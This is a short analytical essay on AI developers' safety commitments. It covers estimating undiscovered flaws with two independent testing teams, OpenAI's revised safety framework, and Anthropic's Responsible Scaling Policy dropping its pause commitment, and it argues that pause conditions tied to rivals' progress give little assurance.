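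Fixing every flaw found in testing doesn't show how many remain. A developer could set a firmer stopping condition by having two teams search independently. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws, so about 5 are still undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, but the developer could at least decide before the search how many undiscovered flaws would be acceptable.

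OpenAI was also rewriting its framework at the time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company accepted that its rules were out of date. It may well have made them stricter, and a developer that has just learned of a new kind of failure has good reason to revise its rules. But if a developer can change its rules during an emergency, they give outsiders little assurance about what will happen in the next one.

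Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training if capabilities outran safety controls. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* describes the replacement as a nonbinding framework that Anthropic expects to change. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

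A serious argument for that condition is that if a careful developer stops alone, a careless one may build the same dangerous system with fewer precautions. But the condition makes the decision to stop depend on how far behind the rivals are. A developer can only estimate that gap, and it has no bearing on how dangerous the developer's own model is. If every developer adopted the condition and the leading ones were close together, none of them would have to pause.
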